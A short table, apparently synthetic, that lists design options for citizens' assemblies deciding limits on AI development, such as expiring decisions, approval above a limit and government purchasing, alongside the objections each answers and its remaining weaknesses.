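| Members add topics and call witnesses | Organisers control the agenda | Members need more time |
| Citizens can submit drafts by petition | Organisers control the agenda, and assemblies bypass organised groups | Wealthy groups can buy signatures |
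| A standing assembly sets limits in advance | Assemblies are too slow | Limits may become outdated |
| Decisions expire after two years | An early decision may become entrenched | Companies can wait for a friendlier assembly |
| Development above a limit needs approval | Assemblies are too slow and lack enforcement | A government must be able and willing to enforce the limit |
| Government buys only approved models | Assemblies lack enforcement | Companies can give up the contracts |
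| A legislature or referendum decides last | Assemblies bypass organised politics and lack enforcement | The process takes longer, and money can influence the campaign |
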